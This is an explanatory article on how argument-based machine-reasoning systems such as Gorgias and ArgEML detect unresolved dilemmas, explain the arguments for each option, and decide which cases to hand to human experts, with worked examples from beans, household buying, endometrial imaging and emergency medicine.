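# Handing a machine's unresolved dilemmas to human experts, with the arguments for each option

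## What is a machine-reasoning dilemma, and why hand it to an expert?

A machine-reasoning dilemma is a case in which a computer program's own rules adequately support two or more incompatible answers and give no reason to prefer one. The notion comes from computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that models reasoning as a contest between arguments for and against a claim. Such dilemmas arise in diagnosis, where the same symptoms can support two diseases, and in law, where two rules can lead to opposite judgments. Kakas and Michael (2020) suggested in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* that a program facing a dilemma might present the arguments for each answer and let a human expert decide.

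### The small wrinkled bean

Their example is a bag of beans, borrowed from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Someone draws beans from the bag, sees that every one is white, and concludes that all beans from this bag are white. Then a black bean comes out. If the generalisation is a strict law, it is now false. Kakas and Michael keep it by reading it as something weaker, a reason to expect white that a better reason can override. Suppose that further draws supply two more such reasons, so that the program now holds three arguments:

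- a1: the bean is from this bag, so it is white.
- a2: the bean is from this bag and small, so it is black.
- a3: the bean is from this bag and wrinkled, so it is green.

A large smooth bean creates no conflict because only a1 applies to it. Both a1 and a2 apply to a small smooth bean and they disagree, but a2 wins because its premises are more specific, including the bean's size as well as everything a1 relies on. The same rule classifies a large wrinkled bean as green.

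All three arguments apply to a bean that is both small and wrinkled. Both a2 and a3 are more specific than a1, which rules out white. Specificity does not rank a2 against a3, because a2 mentions size but not texture, while a3 mentions texture but not size. The program has no other way to rank them, so black and green both remain possible.

An argument is a set of premises linked to a claim they support. One argument attacks another when it counts against it. Here the arguments attack each other by supporting different colours, but an attack can also target a premise or the link between premises and claim. Attack alone cannot decide between a1 and a2, since each attacks the other. Kakas and Michael therefore add a relation of defence, which holds when an argument is strong enough to stand against its attacker. In *Argumentation*, Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022) give the usual condition, which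 is that an argument defends against a conflicting one as long as it does not have lower priority. Two arguments of equal priority can therefore defend against each other.

A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another member and the set defends against every other set that attacks it. (The definition concerns sets because an argument often needs allies, for instance one that answers a challenge to its premises.) For the small wrinkled bean, the check runs as follows:

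1. The set {a1} fails. a2 attacks it, and a1 is too weak to defend.
2. Adding a3 as an ally against a2 does not help, because a3 supports green and so attacks a1 from inside the set.
3. The set {a2} passes. Its attackers are a1, which is weaker, and a3, which is not stronger.
4. The set {a3} passes on the same grounds.
5. The set {a2, a3} fails, because its members attack each other.

A claim is a possible conclusion if at least one acceptable set supports it. A possible conclusion is definite if no conflicting claim is possible. (Logicians often write "credulous" for possible and "skeptical" for definite.) Black is a definite conclusion about the small smooth bean. Black and green are both possible conclusions about the small wrinkled bean, so neither is definite and the program has a dilemma.

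The dilemma comes from the program's arguments, not from the bean, which has only one colour. A small change to those arguments can remove the dilemma. One such change is to add a priority argument, which states that one argument is stronger than another. If the program were given a priority argument that size is a better guide than texture, black would become definite. Adding an argument can also create a dilemma. Before the program acquired a3, black would have been its definite conclusion for the small wrinkled bean, though perhaps a wrong one, since "definite" means only that none of the program's own arguments oppose the conclusion.

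Some dilemmas depend on what somebody cares about rather than on a hidden fact of this sort. Dietz and colleagues describe an assistant that helps a user judge a restaurant from its online reviews. A middling average score supports one argument for the restaurant and another against it, with no priority between the two. The user's tastes can supply priorities among the arguments from the reviews. In this case, the user avoids expensive places but likes good food. The program doesn't know these preferences by itself, so it makes sense to get them from the user.

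### Conflict, ignorance and low confidence

A program can also fail to reach a conclusion for other reasons, which need different remedies. Suppose the bean comes from another bag. None of the three arguments applies, so no colour is a possible conclusion. Dietz and colleagues distinguish this from a dilemma. In their account, a theory made of learned arguments abstains where its conditions are not met, and records a dilemma where its arguments conflict. When the theory abstains, there is no dilemma to give an expert. The program needs more information, which may come from a question to the user, a further test or more examples of beans from the other bag.

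*InfoGatherer* (2026), a system that questions users before it answers medical or legal queries, measures ignorance and conflict separately. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that allows belief to be assigned to a group of hypotheses as well as to a single one. For example, a patient with a sore throat and a cough might have an allergy, flu or COVID. Belief assigned to all three as a group represents ignorance, while belief divided between flu alone and COVID alone represents conflict. The system first chooses questions that are predicted to reduce ignorance. Once ignorance is low enough, it chooses questions that distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, which in this example means asking about loss of smell.

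The separation is only partial. When two sources contradict each other, the system's rule for combining them transfers the contradictory share of belief to the whole group of hypotheses, where it is indistinguishable from ignorance. This guards against overconfidence, but it also means that when two textbooks disagree, the system could ask the patient another question, even though the patient can't resolve the disagreement.

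Low confidence differs from conflict and ignorance because it describes a number. Many statistical classifiers assign a probability to each possible answer. A common safeguard is a reject option, which makes the model withhold its answer when the highest probability falls below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold makes the model reject more cases (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) divide rejections into two types. Ambiguity rejection applies to cases in a region where the right answer is itself unclear, and novelty rejection applies to cases unlike those in the training data. Ambiguity resembles conflict and novelty resembles ignorance, but a low score alone does not show which of them caused it.

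Nor does a high score rule conflict out. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, split the evidence behind a prediction into support S⁺ and opposition S⁻. In a standard two-way classifier, confidence depends only on the difference between them. Their conflict score compares the smaller side with the total:

C = 2 · min(S⁺, S⁻) / (S⁺ + S⁻)

It is 0 when all the evidence agrees and 1 when the two sides balance. Four invented cases show how little confidence and conflict need have to do with each other:

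| Support | Opposition | Confidence | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88.1% | 0 |
| 11 | 9 | 88.1% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 52.5% | 0 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 52.5% | 0.99 |

The case with 11 units of support and 9 of opposition would pass a threshold of 80%, although nearly half of its evidence favours the other answer. The case with 0.1 units of support, which has hardly any evidence and no disagreement, would fail.

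Opoku and Banahene found mixed evidence that conflict of this kind predicts mistakes. On several data sets, the conflict score helped to rank cases by risk of error after they accounted for confidence. The largest gain was 0.144 in AUC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some finance tasks the relation reversed, and confident predictions with little conflict were riskier. Their score also does not test for dilemmas as defined above. A classifier adds up its evidence on one scale and nearly always favors one side, while the bean program has no common scale on which to weigh smallness against wrinkles.

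The first step with a low score is therefore to find its cause. If the cause is ignorance, the machine needs more information. Information may also resolve a dilemma, if some further fact would rank the arguments. If no such fact is available, someone has to choose. Xia and Bowers (2025), in *AF-XRAY*, make this point about legal cases, where conflicts among arguments can leave some of them undecided until somebody adds an assumption or makes a choice. Their software displays the alternative solutions and marks the attacks that a user would have to set aside to reach each one. *ABDA-NL* (2026), another tool for exploring cases, lists pairs of rules with contradictory conclusions and lets the user prefer one side. Neither tool can supply the reason for the preference, which has to come from the user.

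### The proposal and the reasoning behind it

Kakas and Michael made their proposal in a survey of how argumentation and machine learning fit together. They concede that two rival predictions about a bean may not look like a satisfactory result, but reply that the program can at least give the reasons for each. Those reasons can show where further learning should concentrate. They could also help people choose between the predictions: "potentially, the resolution of such reasoning dilemmas could be offloaded to human experts". Kakas and Michael describe this as a more symbiotic relation, in which people and machines reach a decision together.

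Kakas and Michael word the proposal tentatively, with "potentially" and "could", and the survey contains no experiment in which an expert resolves a dilemma. They do not specify which dilemmas deserve an expert's time, or how the program should present the arguments beyond doing so in a suitable way. They mention a framework, then in preparation, that would consider whether a program's arguments suit the particular person reading them.

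They argue that the arrangement is feasible because people themselves reason by argument. They draw on decades of work in cognitive science and philosophy, particularly that of the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argued in 2011 that people reason largely to justify their conclusions against objections. If that is right, a program that works with arguments produces the kind of material people already use, and an expert should be able to use it without learning how the program works.

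This support for the proposal remains a hypothesis. Even if people do reason by argument, an expert who reads a machine's arguments for black and for green may not pick the right colour. Mercier and Sperber's theory may even give some cause for worry. As Dietz and colleagues describe it, people argue to defend positions they hold. An expert who already leans towards green could then use the arguments for green in a balanced display to confirm that view, becoming more certain without becoming more accurate.

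Kakas reports early evidence on part of this from a pilot experiment with COGNICA, a program that uses argumentation to model how people reason with everyday "if … then" statements. Participants answered questions about a short text that typically contained three to five such statements. They then saw the program's answers and explanations and could reconsider. When a participant's conclusion differed from the program's, the participant switched in around 50% of cases. Kakas also observed a drift towards more careful reasoning as the session went on. Participants evidently responded to the answers and explanations together, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of learning that the program disagreed. Kakas also does not report how many of the switches were corrections. The experiment did not test dilemmas, in which participants would see an argument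 for each of two answers and choose between them.

### Handing over, over-reliance and team accuracy

Handing over a case, often called deferral in the research literature, means the program leaves the decision to a person. When the program gives advice instead, it names an answer that the person may overrule. In the arrangement Kakas and Michael have in mind, the program itself would settle the small smooth bean and hand over the small wrinkled one.

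Over-reliance means following a machine's advice when the advice is wrong. A COGNICA participant would be over-relying, for example, if they replaced a correct answer with the program's mistaken one. Handing over a dilemma should reduce this danger because the program recommends nothing, but the display can still favour one option by giving it a longer or more fluent argument.

Team accuracy is the share of all cases that end in a correct decision, whether the program or the person made it. Its ingredients appear in the measures that Prentzas, Gavrielidou and colleagues, in *Argumentation-based Explainable Machine Learning (ArgEML)*, use to judge a learned set of arguments: definite accuracy (the share of all cases with a definite and correct conclusion), definite errors (the share with a definite and wrong one) and ambiguity (the share left as dilemmas). If every case falls under one of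 these headings and the expert decides all the dilemmas, then

team accuracy = definite accuracy + ambiguity × the expert's accuracy on the dilemmas.

Suppose a program faces 1,000 cases. It reaches a conclusion on 800, gets 760 of those right, and hands the other 200 to an expert as dilemmas with two options each. If the expert decides 150 of the dilemmas correctly, the team's accuracy is 91%. Tossing a coin for each dilemma would give about 86%, five percentage points less. An expert who got only 90 of the 200 right would do slightly worse than the coin.

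The relevant figure is the expert's accuracy on the dilemmas, which may be well below their accuracy on ordinary cases if the cases where the program's arguments conflict are also hard for people. Even a perfect expert could not raise this team's accuracy above 96%, because no one reviews the 40 definite errors.

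## How does an argument-based system find a dilemma and explain each side?

The bean program ranks its arguments in one fixed way, by how specific they are. Practical decisions often need rankings that change with circumstances, such as a preference for saving money that applies only when money is short. In Gorgias, a system that Kakas and others have developed since the 1990s, the programmer writes each such ranking as an argument. *GORGIAS* (Kakas, Moraitis and Spanoudakis, 2018) describes applications in fields including medicine, firewall management and product pricing.

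### How Gorgias tests an option

In Gorgias, an object-level argument supports a claim about the problem itself, such as "buy this bag". A priority argument ranks one argument above another, and its own premises can limit when the ranking holds. If priority arguments contradict each other, the author can add a higher-level priority argument that ranks them.

To test an option, Gorgias assembles a composite argument, which joins one or more object-level arguments to the priority arguments that strengthen them. A composite argument attacks another when the two conflict and the attacker is at least as strong. Strength works by matching. If the target contains a priority argument that ranks it above the attacker, the attacker must contain one that ranks it above the target. (In the bean example, a weak argument could attack but could not defend. In Gorgias, a composite argument that is too weak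 does not attack at all.)

A composite argument is admissible if it has no internal conflict and attacks back every argument that attacks it. An option supported by an admissible argument is a possible conclusion, which Kakas and colleagues call a "good" solution. It is the "best" solution if no rival option has admissible support. In a dilemma, two or more options are good, so none is best.

### To buy or not to buy

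Prentzas and colleagues illustrate the test with a household policy. Normally we buy something we need even if the need is not urgent, but when we are low on funds we may not buy it. Their program contains four arguments:

- Need: we need the object, so buy it.
- No urgency: the need is not urgent, so do not buy it.
- Default priority: the need argument is stronger than the no-urgency argument.
- Low-funds priority: when funds are low, the no-urgency argument is stronger than the need argument.

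Suppose we need an object, the need is not urgent and funds are low. All four arguments apply, and the test runs as follows:

1. The set {need} fails. The set {no urgency, low-funds priority} attacks it, and {need} contains no ranking with which to attack back.
2. The set {need, default priority} passes. It now has a ranking in its own favour, which matches the low-funds priority on the other side, so it can attack back. "Buy" is a possible conclusion.
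3. The set {no urgency, low-funds priority} passes for the same reason. "Do not buy" is a possible conclusion.
4. Any set that contains both the need argument and the no-urgency argument fails, because its members conflict.

The two priority arguments contradict each other, and the program has nothing that ranks one above the other. The result is a dilemma. Small changes to the case or the program remove it:

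| Situation | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The need is urgent | Buy |
| The need is not urgent and funds are adequate | Buy |
| The need is not urgent and funds are low | Dilemma |
| The same, after someone adds a rule that the low-funds priority outranks the default | Do not buy |

The dilemma comes from the word "may" in the policy, and Prentzas and colleagues regard it as the right result. People who follow the policy will sometimes buy in such a case and sometimes not, so records of their purchases will contain both outcomes. The researchers argue that a program learned from those records should keep the ambiguity and give its reasons, because forcing an answer would misrepresent the policy.

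However, whoever wrote the policy can resolve this dilemma by adding one rule, without special expertise. Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas (2026), in *rAIson*, give a salary-negotiation policy with the same structure that already includes such a rule. By default, the program refuses an offer slightly below the expected salary, but it accepts if planned raises would bring the salary well above expectations within two years. A higher priority argument ranks the exception above the default, so no dilemma arises. The rAIson platform, a commercial product that runs on Gorgias, asks developers questions in ordinary language and has them settle such conflicts themselves while they write the policy, before any case comes up.

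Settling every conflict in advance is hard because new ones appear when conditions combine. Kakas and colleagues use the example of a shopper who prefers cheap meat. Pork and chicken are both cheap, so they tie. The shopper prefers pork in winter, which breaks the tie, but also prefers chicken when it is local. In a winter week with cheap local chicken, those two preferences conflict until the shopper adds that local produce matters more than the season. Kakas and colleagues recommend searching for such combinations and asking the user about each one. A policy with many conditions has far more combinations than anyone would want to be asked about, so some dilemmas are likely to remain until a real case exposes them.

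### From a supporting set to an explanation

When Gorgias finds an admissible argument, it returns a list of rule names. In *Application Level Explanations for Argumentation-based Decision Making*, Spanoudakis, Kakas and Koumi show how to turn this list into readable text with three parts. The attributive part gives the reasons for the claim, drawn from the object-level arguments. The contrastive part uses the priority arguments to explain why those reasons outweigh rival ones. The actionable part names any assumption that still needs checking. In *Argumentation*, Dietz, Kakas and Michael ask for the same three qualities.

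An assumption enters when a premise is missing from the facts of the case and the author has allowed Gorgias to suppose it. Spanoudakis and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts a user's social media posts. The user wants to hide posts about politics. If a political post comes from the user's manager, the program should hide it when it is negative and mark it as important when it is positive. A political post arrives from the manager, with no information about its tone. Asked whether it can hide the post, Gorgias assumes that the post is negative and returns a list of seven items, made up of this assumption, one object-level argument and five priority arguments. The software then processes the list:

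1. It picks out the priority arguments and works out the level of each.
2. It drops lower priority arguments that a higher one already covers.
3. It follows each remaining priority argument down to the object-level argument that lost. On the way it collects the losing option, the facts for and against, and the conditions that tipped the balance.
4. It prints the claim with its supporting facts, then each losing option with the reason it lost, then any assumption.

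The resulting text gives three reasons for hiding the post: it is new, it is about politics and it is negative. It then lists the weaker reasons for other treatments. One is that the post came from the manager, but that reason is overridden when the post is negative. The text ends with a warning that the negative tone "is an assumption and needs to be confirmed", which the user can do by reading the post.

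Spanoudakis and colleagues also give a version of the buying example in which nobody has established whether the need for a bag is urgent. If we apply their method to both sides of that dilemma, the two explanations look roughly like this:

| | Buy the bag | Do not buy the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the claim | We need it. | The need is not urgent. |
| Why it outweighs the rival reason | Need normally counts for more than lack of urgency. | Lack of urgency counts for more when funds are low. |
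| What to check | Nothing | Whether the need really is not urgent |

The last row is useful because it identifies dilemmas that a fact could resolve. If the need turns out to be urgent, for example, the case against buying fails and no one has to weigh the two sides.

In an ordinary case, the middle row shows why one side won, but in a dilemma it can mislead. Both sides then have an argument that counts as winning, and each explanation presents its own reason as the stronger one. An expert who read only the explanation for buying would reasonably think the matter was settled. The expert needs to know that the program has no ranking between the default and the low-funds exception. The method builds each explanation from a single supporting set, and neither set shows that the ranking is missing, so a display for experts would have to add this.

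How much an explanation helps also depends on who wrote the arguments. Medica, another Gorgias program that Spanoudakis and colleagues describe, decides who may see a patient's medical records under the law of one EU country. Its explanations cite the articles of legislation behind each decision, and a person who wants fuller access can ask what further information would justify it. A requester who disagrees with the decision can look up the article and dispute how it was applied, which is easy because the arguments come from a text that people had already written for each other.

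### Learning the arguments from data

ArgEML, the method behind the accuracy measures introduced earlier, produces a Gorgias program from examples with known answers. Prentzas and colleagues divide the learning into four steps:

1. Choose the features. The developers select the measurements that the arguments may mention, usually by checking which ones correlate with the answer.
2. Start from a few broad arguments. Together they should cover nearly all the examples, and each should have few conditions. The developers can search for them directly or train a conventional model and extract rules from it.
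3. Correct errors. For each broad argument, the method looks for conditions that pick out the examples on which the argument supports the wrong answer. It then adds an exception with the opposite claim, and a priority argument that makes the exception stronger than the original.
4. Reduce dilemmas. For each pair of conflicting arguments, the method examines the examples that both cover and looks for conditions under which one side is usually right. These become conditional priority arguments.

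Steps 3 and 4 repeat until definite errors and dilemmas fall below limits the developers chose, or until further rounds bring no improvement. The aim is a "sufficiently good" theory that also explains itself, so some dilemmas may remain. In *Explainable Machine Learning via Argumentation*, Prentzas, Pattichis and Kakas (2023) describe these as cases where, given the available training data, it is more appropriate to analyse the alternatives than to predict.

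Strict limits on the number of dilemmas lead the method to add more priority arguments, and each new one can turn a dilemma into a definite but wrong answer. A looser limit leaves more cases as dilemmas, so whether a learned program treats a case as a dilemma depends partly on how long the developers kept refining it.

### The endometrial images

Prentzas and colleagues tried the method on images from hysteroscopy, in which a doctor examines the inside of the womb with a small camera. The data came from an earlier project on the early detection of endometrial cancer (cancer of the womb's lining). Of the 445 records, 236 were abnormal (labelled "malignant" in the study) and 209 were normal (labelled "benign"). The developers used 400 records for training and 45 for testing, and set limits of 20% for definite errors and 30% for dilemmas.

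The arguments refer to nine measurements of image texture, most of which are based on differences in brightness between pairs of pixels. Contrast is high where brightness changes sharply, homogeneity is high where neighbouring pixels look alike, and entropy is high where the pattern is irregular.

For the broad arguments, the developers trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and extracted rules from it. They kept four, here labelled B1 and B2 for benign and M1 and M2 for malignant:

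| Argument | Conditions | Training cases covered | Wrong before correction | Wrong after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Mean pixel difference above 1.65, entropy above 5.25 | 48% | 21% | 17% |
| B2 | Contrast above 4.89, energy at most 0.06 | 50% | 22% | 18% |
| M1 | Contrast at most 5.03, difference entropy above 1.30 | 50% | 28% | 18% |
| M2 | Mean pixel difference at most 1.65, homogeneity above 0.45 | 50% | 28% | 20% |

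These four arguments cover 99.75% of the training records, and about two of them apply to most records. The developers corrected M1, for example, because too many of the 201 training records it applied to were benign. They found that high difference homogeneity with low energy was a sign of the benign ones, so they added an exception that supports "benign" under those conditions and outranks M1. They made the exception weaker than M2 so that it wouldn't interfere elsewhere.

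The developers then looked at conflicts between the broad arguments themselves. B1 and M2 can never conflict, because one requires a mean pixel difference above 1.65 and the other requires 1.65 or less. The remaining pairs produced 20 dilemmas. Eight of these set B2 against M2, and most of the eight were benign, so the developers ranked B2 above M2 by default. They reversed the ranking for images with homogeneity between 0.454 and 0.46, and added a higher-priority argument that puts the reversal above the default. This has the same structure as the buying policy with its extra rule. The reversal looks fragile, since a range 0.006 wide may fit a handful of training images better than it fits tumours in general.

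The system reached a definite, correct conclusion on 32 of the 45 test records (71%) and a definite, wrong one on 8 (18%). The other 5 (11%) were dilemmas. The training figures were 72%, 18% and 10%, so performance held up on new data. But the developers tested on a single split of the data and didn't use cross-validation, which repeats the test on different splits. With 45 records, a standard 95% interval for the dilemma rate runs from about 5% to 24%.

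Even an expert who resolved all five dilemmas correctly would raise test-set accuracy only from 71% to 82%, because the expert would never see the eight cases where the system gave a definite but wrong answer.

Prentzas later presented an automated version of the method and compared it with random forests. On the test portion of ACSRS, a medical data set of 200 records, 77% of the program's definite predictions were correct, as were 78% of the random forest's predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the argument-based program, because it could leave dilemmas unanswered while the random forest had to answer every case. If each dilemma gets half credit, the argument-based program's accuracy falls to 71%.

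### The two groups of dilemmas

Every conclusion comes with a list of the rules behind it, so cases with the same list share a pattern of reasoning. Prentzas and colleagues sorted the 400 training records on this basis:

| Pattern of explanation | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 together, with B2 answering the exception to B1 | 170 | Benign, 83% correct |
| M1 alone | 142 | Malignant, 78% correct |
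| M1 and M2 together, with M2 answering the exception to M1 | 16 | Malignant, about 70% correct |
| B1 alone | 14 | Benign, about 70% correct |
| M1 and M2 against the exceptions to both | 28 | Dilemma |
| B1 and B2 against the exceptions to both | 14 | Dilemma |
| Other patterns | 16 | Not reported |

The groups offer a rough guide to confidence, since a definite conclusion in the largest group deserves more trust than one based on B1 alone. They also show where the dilemmas come from. In the largest group, the exception to B1 attacks B1, but B2 outranks that exception and so protects B1. "Benign" is then definite. In the group of 14 dilemmas, the exception to B2 applies as well, which gives four rankings at once:

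- The exception to B1 outranks B1.
- B1 outranks the exception to B2.
- The exception to B2 outranks B2.
- B2 outranks the exception to B1.

The rankings form a circle. The set {B1, B2} passes the test because each member can attack the exception that threatens the other. The two exceptions protect each other in the same way, so they also pass, and both "benign" and "malignant" are possible. The group of 28 has the same structure, with M1 and M2 supporting "malignant" and their exceptions supporting "benign".

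Unlike the buying dilemma, which arose because a ranking was missing, these dilemmas arise because the program's rankings contradict each other when all four arguments apply. Half of the rankings came from correcting errors, and at least one of the others was added to limit the side effects of a correction. This circle of rankings could mean that the images are hard to classify, or it could be a by-product of patching each argument separately. Prentzas and colleagues list the 42 records as dilemmas but don't say how many were malignant, which would help to distinguish the two possibilities. If nearly all the records in a group were benign, one more priority argument would settle most of them, and there would be little reason to involve an expert.

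### Could a clinician weigh these arguments?

For the group of 14, an expert who asked for the program's reasons would receive the following:

| Reasons for "benign" | Reasons for "malignant" |
|---|---|
| B1: mean pixel difference above 1.65, entropy above 5.25 | Exception to B1: mean pixel difference above 1.66, difference homogeneity at most 0.45 |
| B2: contrast above 4.89, energy at most 0.06 | Exception to B2: difference entropy above 1.67, entropy at most 5.93, difference energy at most 0.19 |

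A gynaecologist would probably find these arguments hard to weigh. Every image in the group has a mean pixel difference above 1.66 and entropy between 5.25 and 5.93, and each of these facts satisfies a condition for "benign" and a condition for "malignant". The conditions make sense as the output of a procedure that searches for dividing lines in the data, but they do not describe anything a doctor learns to look for.

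Prentzas and colleagues recognise part of the problem and suggest, for later work, replacing the numbers with words such as low, medium and high. This would make the text easier to read, but an expert would still have to decide whether low homogeneity is a better sign of cancer than high contrast is of a benign growth, and would probably have no opinion.

The endometrial arguments lack a reason to believe that the measurement bears on the disease. *From ML Predictions to Informed Diagnostic Assistance Using the Toulmin Model* (Marginean and Groza, 2026) uses a scheme with a place for such a reason. It breaks an image-based diagnosis of the retina into the parts that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin identified in everyday arguments, including the claim, the grounds for it, the warrant that connects the grounds to the claim, and the rebuttal, which covers the circumstances in which the claim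 would fail. The endometrial arguments have claims and grounds, and their exceptions work as rebuttals, but their only warrant is that the pattern held in most of the training images, which a doctor can't challenge from medical knowledge.

The fault lies more with the choice of features than with the method. Prentzas, Pattichis and Kakas also applied ArgEML to data on strokes, where the features included the narrowing of an artery, the size of the plaque and any earlier strokes or warning attacks, all of which a vascular specialist already thinks about. Nicolaou, Pantzaris and colleagues, in *An Explainable AI model in the assessment of Multiple Sclerosis*, combined texture measurements of brain lesions with demographic and neurological data, so at least some of the features are familiar to a doctor. In Gorgias programs whose arguments come from medical knowledge, such as the gynaecology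 assistant GAID, the premises are symptoms and test results.

*Advancing AI explainability with an argumentation-based machine learning approach* (2024), a University of Cyprus thesis that covers the stroke and endometrial data as well as brain aneurysms, describes ArgEML's output as "peer explanations" of the form that medical experts would give. Like a colleague defending a diagnosis, ArgEML gives reasons and explains why they outweigh the alternatives. But its reasons can include measurements that a colleague would not usually cite, such as a mean pixel difference of 1.66.

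An expert could still help in these cases, because a gynaecologist can look at the image itself and may know about the patient's bleeding, age and other test results, none of which are among the nine measurements. That knowledge might resolve the dilemma without the program's arguments. The program would then only need to pick out the case, and a note that it could not decide might be as useful as the two explanations. Testing this would require clinicians to judge the same images with and without the explanations. Prentzas and colleagues did not ask any expert to resolve the dilemmas in this study, and they leave the role of experts in evaluating the method to future work.

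## Which cases should go to the expert?

Handing over every dilemma is the simplest policy. It would have given the expert only five cases from the 45 endometrial test images, but a busier service might find the workload a burden. The policy also assumes that experts help most with dilemmas. In some dilemmas, one answer may be likely enough for the program to guess well, while some definite conclusions are wrong too often to accept without review.

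Engineers and statisticians have studied which cases to hand over since the 1950s, mostly for classifiers that attach a probability to each answer. An argument-based program doesn't do this, but its developers can estimate the probabilities by counting past cases. Suppose the same arguments conflicted in 20 earlier cases, of which 14 turned out benign and 6 malignant. The estimated probabilities are then 0.7 for benign and 0.3 for malignant. If the program had to answer, its best answer would be "benign", with a 0.3 chance of error.

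### The cost of asking

The oldest rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition. It assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed loss to asking the expert. The average loss from answering then equals the chance of error, so the program should hand over a case when that chance exceeds the loss from asking. If the loss from asking is 0.2, the program should hand over the case above, where the chance of error is 0.3, which lowers the average loss by 0.1 per case.

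At that cost, the program answers only when its favoured option has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which uses the same cost of 0.2, points out that the exact figure above 0.8 makes no difference. But a small sample may not show which side of 0.8 a case falls on. Fourteen benign cases out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Chow derived his rule for known probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later researchers showed that the rule does badly when the estimates are far off, and proposed using several thresholds related to the different answers.

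Chow's rule applies to definite conclusions as well as dilemmas. In the endometrial study, the argument M1 alone produced 142 definite conclusions on the training images, and 78% of them were correct. With a 22% chance of error, all 142 would go to the expert, along with the two smaller groups that were about 70% correct. These three groups make up 43% of the training images, before counting any dilemmas. The largest group, at 83% correct, would stay with the program, as would a group of dilemmas in which nine cases in ten were benign. The expert would see some of the definite errors that go unreviewed under the simple policy, but the queue would be much longer.

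Some errors are also worse than others. If missing a cancer carries a penalty of 10 and a false alarm a penalty of 1, then "benign" has an expected penalty of 3 in the example and "malignant" has 0.7. The program's best guess changes to "malignant", but asking the expert still has a lower penalty than either answer, at 0.2.

The rule cannot be applied when no fact would make either answer wrong. The household that "may not" buy when funds are low could count its past purchases, but the count would only show what it usually does. Such a choice belongs to the household, however difficult it is to ask.

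### Comparing the machine with the expert

Setting a fixed penalty for asking means treating the expert as equally useful on every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed comparing the machine's expected error with the expert's on the same case, which they call learning to defer. They describe a melanoma detector that does badly on tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the machine's uncertain answer.

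The same thing can happen with the 0.7 to 0.3 split. Suppose the clinic arrived at its cost of 0.2 by assuming that the expert errs in 15% of cases and adding 0.05 for the expert's time. On this particular clash of arguments, however, the expert errs 35% of the time:

| | Chance of error | Expert's time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program answers "benign" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Handing over, as the clinic assumed | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
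| Handing over, in fact | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Handing over adds five mistakes per 100 cases and wastes the expert's time. Madras and colleagues prove that their approach reduces to the older one when the expert's loss is the same on every case, which the clinic had wrongly assumed.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule if only accuracy matters, which is to hand a case over when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine's favoured answer. The system has to estimate these two probabilities from past cases that come with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Their method treats "hand over" as one more answer the classifier can give. With two diagnoses, the classifier produces three scores and acts on the highest. Training always rewards a high score for the correct diagnosis, but rewards a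 high score for handing over only on cases where the expert was right.

A developer could instead train the classifier first, estimate the expert's reliability separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A classifier that can only draw a straight dividing line will probably fit neither group if it is trained on both. If it is trained together with the hand-over rule, the rule can send the larger group to the expert and the classifier can fit the smaller one.

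For dilemmas, the main obstacle is likely to be a lack of data. The endometrial program left only 42 of its 400 training records as dilemmas. If an expert had decided all 42 and got about 65% right, a 95% interval for the expert's true accuracy would run from roughly 50% to 78%, too wide to show whether the expert beats a program that is right 70% of the time. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 350 decided dilemmas. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, since these tend to show common trends. The records should also come from experts who had the arguments in front of them, because their accuracy may be different without them.

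### Does the expert know something the data lack?

An expert who can examine the patient has more to offer on a dilemma than one who sees only the program's measurements. Overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of expert a clinic has, because someone with valuable extra information can still use the rest of the evidence badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for the extra information itself:

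1. Find pairs of cases that are identical, or nearly so, in the recorded data.
2. Count the expert's mistakes across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two decisions. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, starting from the original decisions. If almost every reshuffled version contains more mistakes than the original, the expert was telling the paired cases apart by something outside the data.

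The researchers applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days.

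| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Decisions correct | Share of those needing admission who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The score looks at least as good as the doctors. A threshold of 2 misses slightly more patients who need admission, but it spares many others a stay in hospital. The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. In 44 pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed admission. Swapping the decisions changed the number of mistakes only in these pairs. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them, and fewer than one in 1,000 random reshufflings of the decisions did as well.

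The doctors therefore had information that no algorithm trained on those nine facts could reproduce. For instance, they could ask whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for how the decision affects the outcome, although admitting a patient may well change it. The method also needs close matches, which become rare when the data contain many measurements for each patient.

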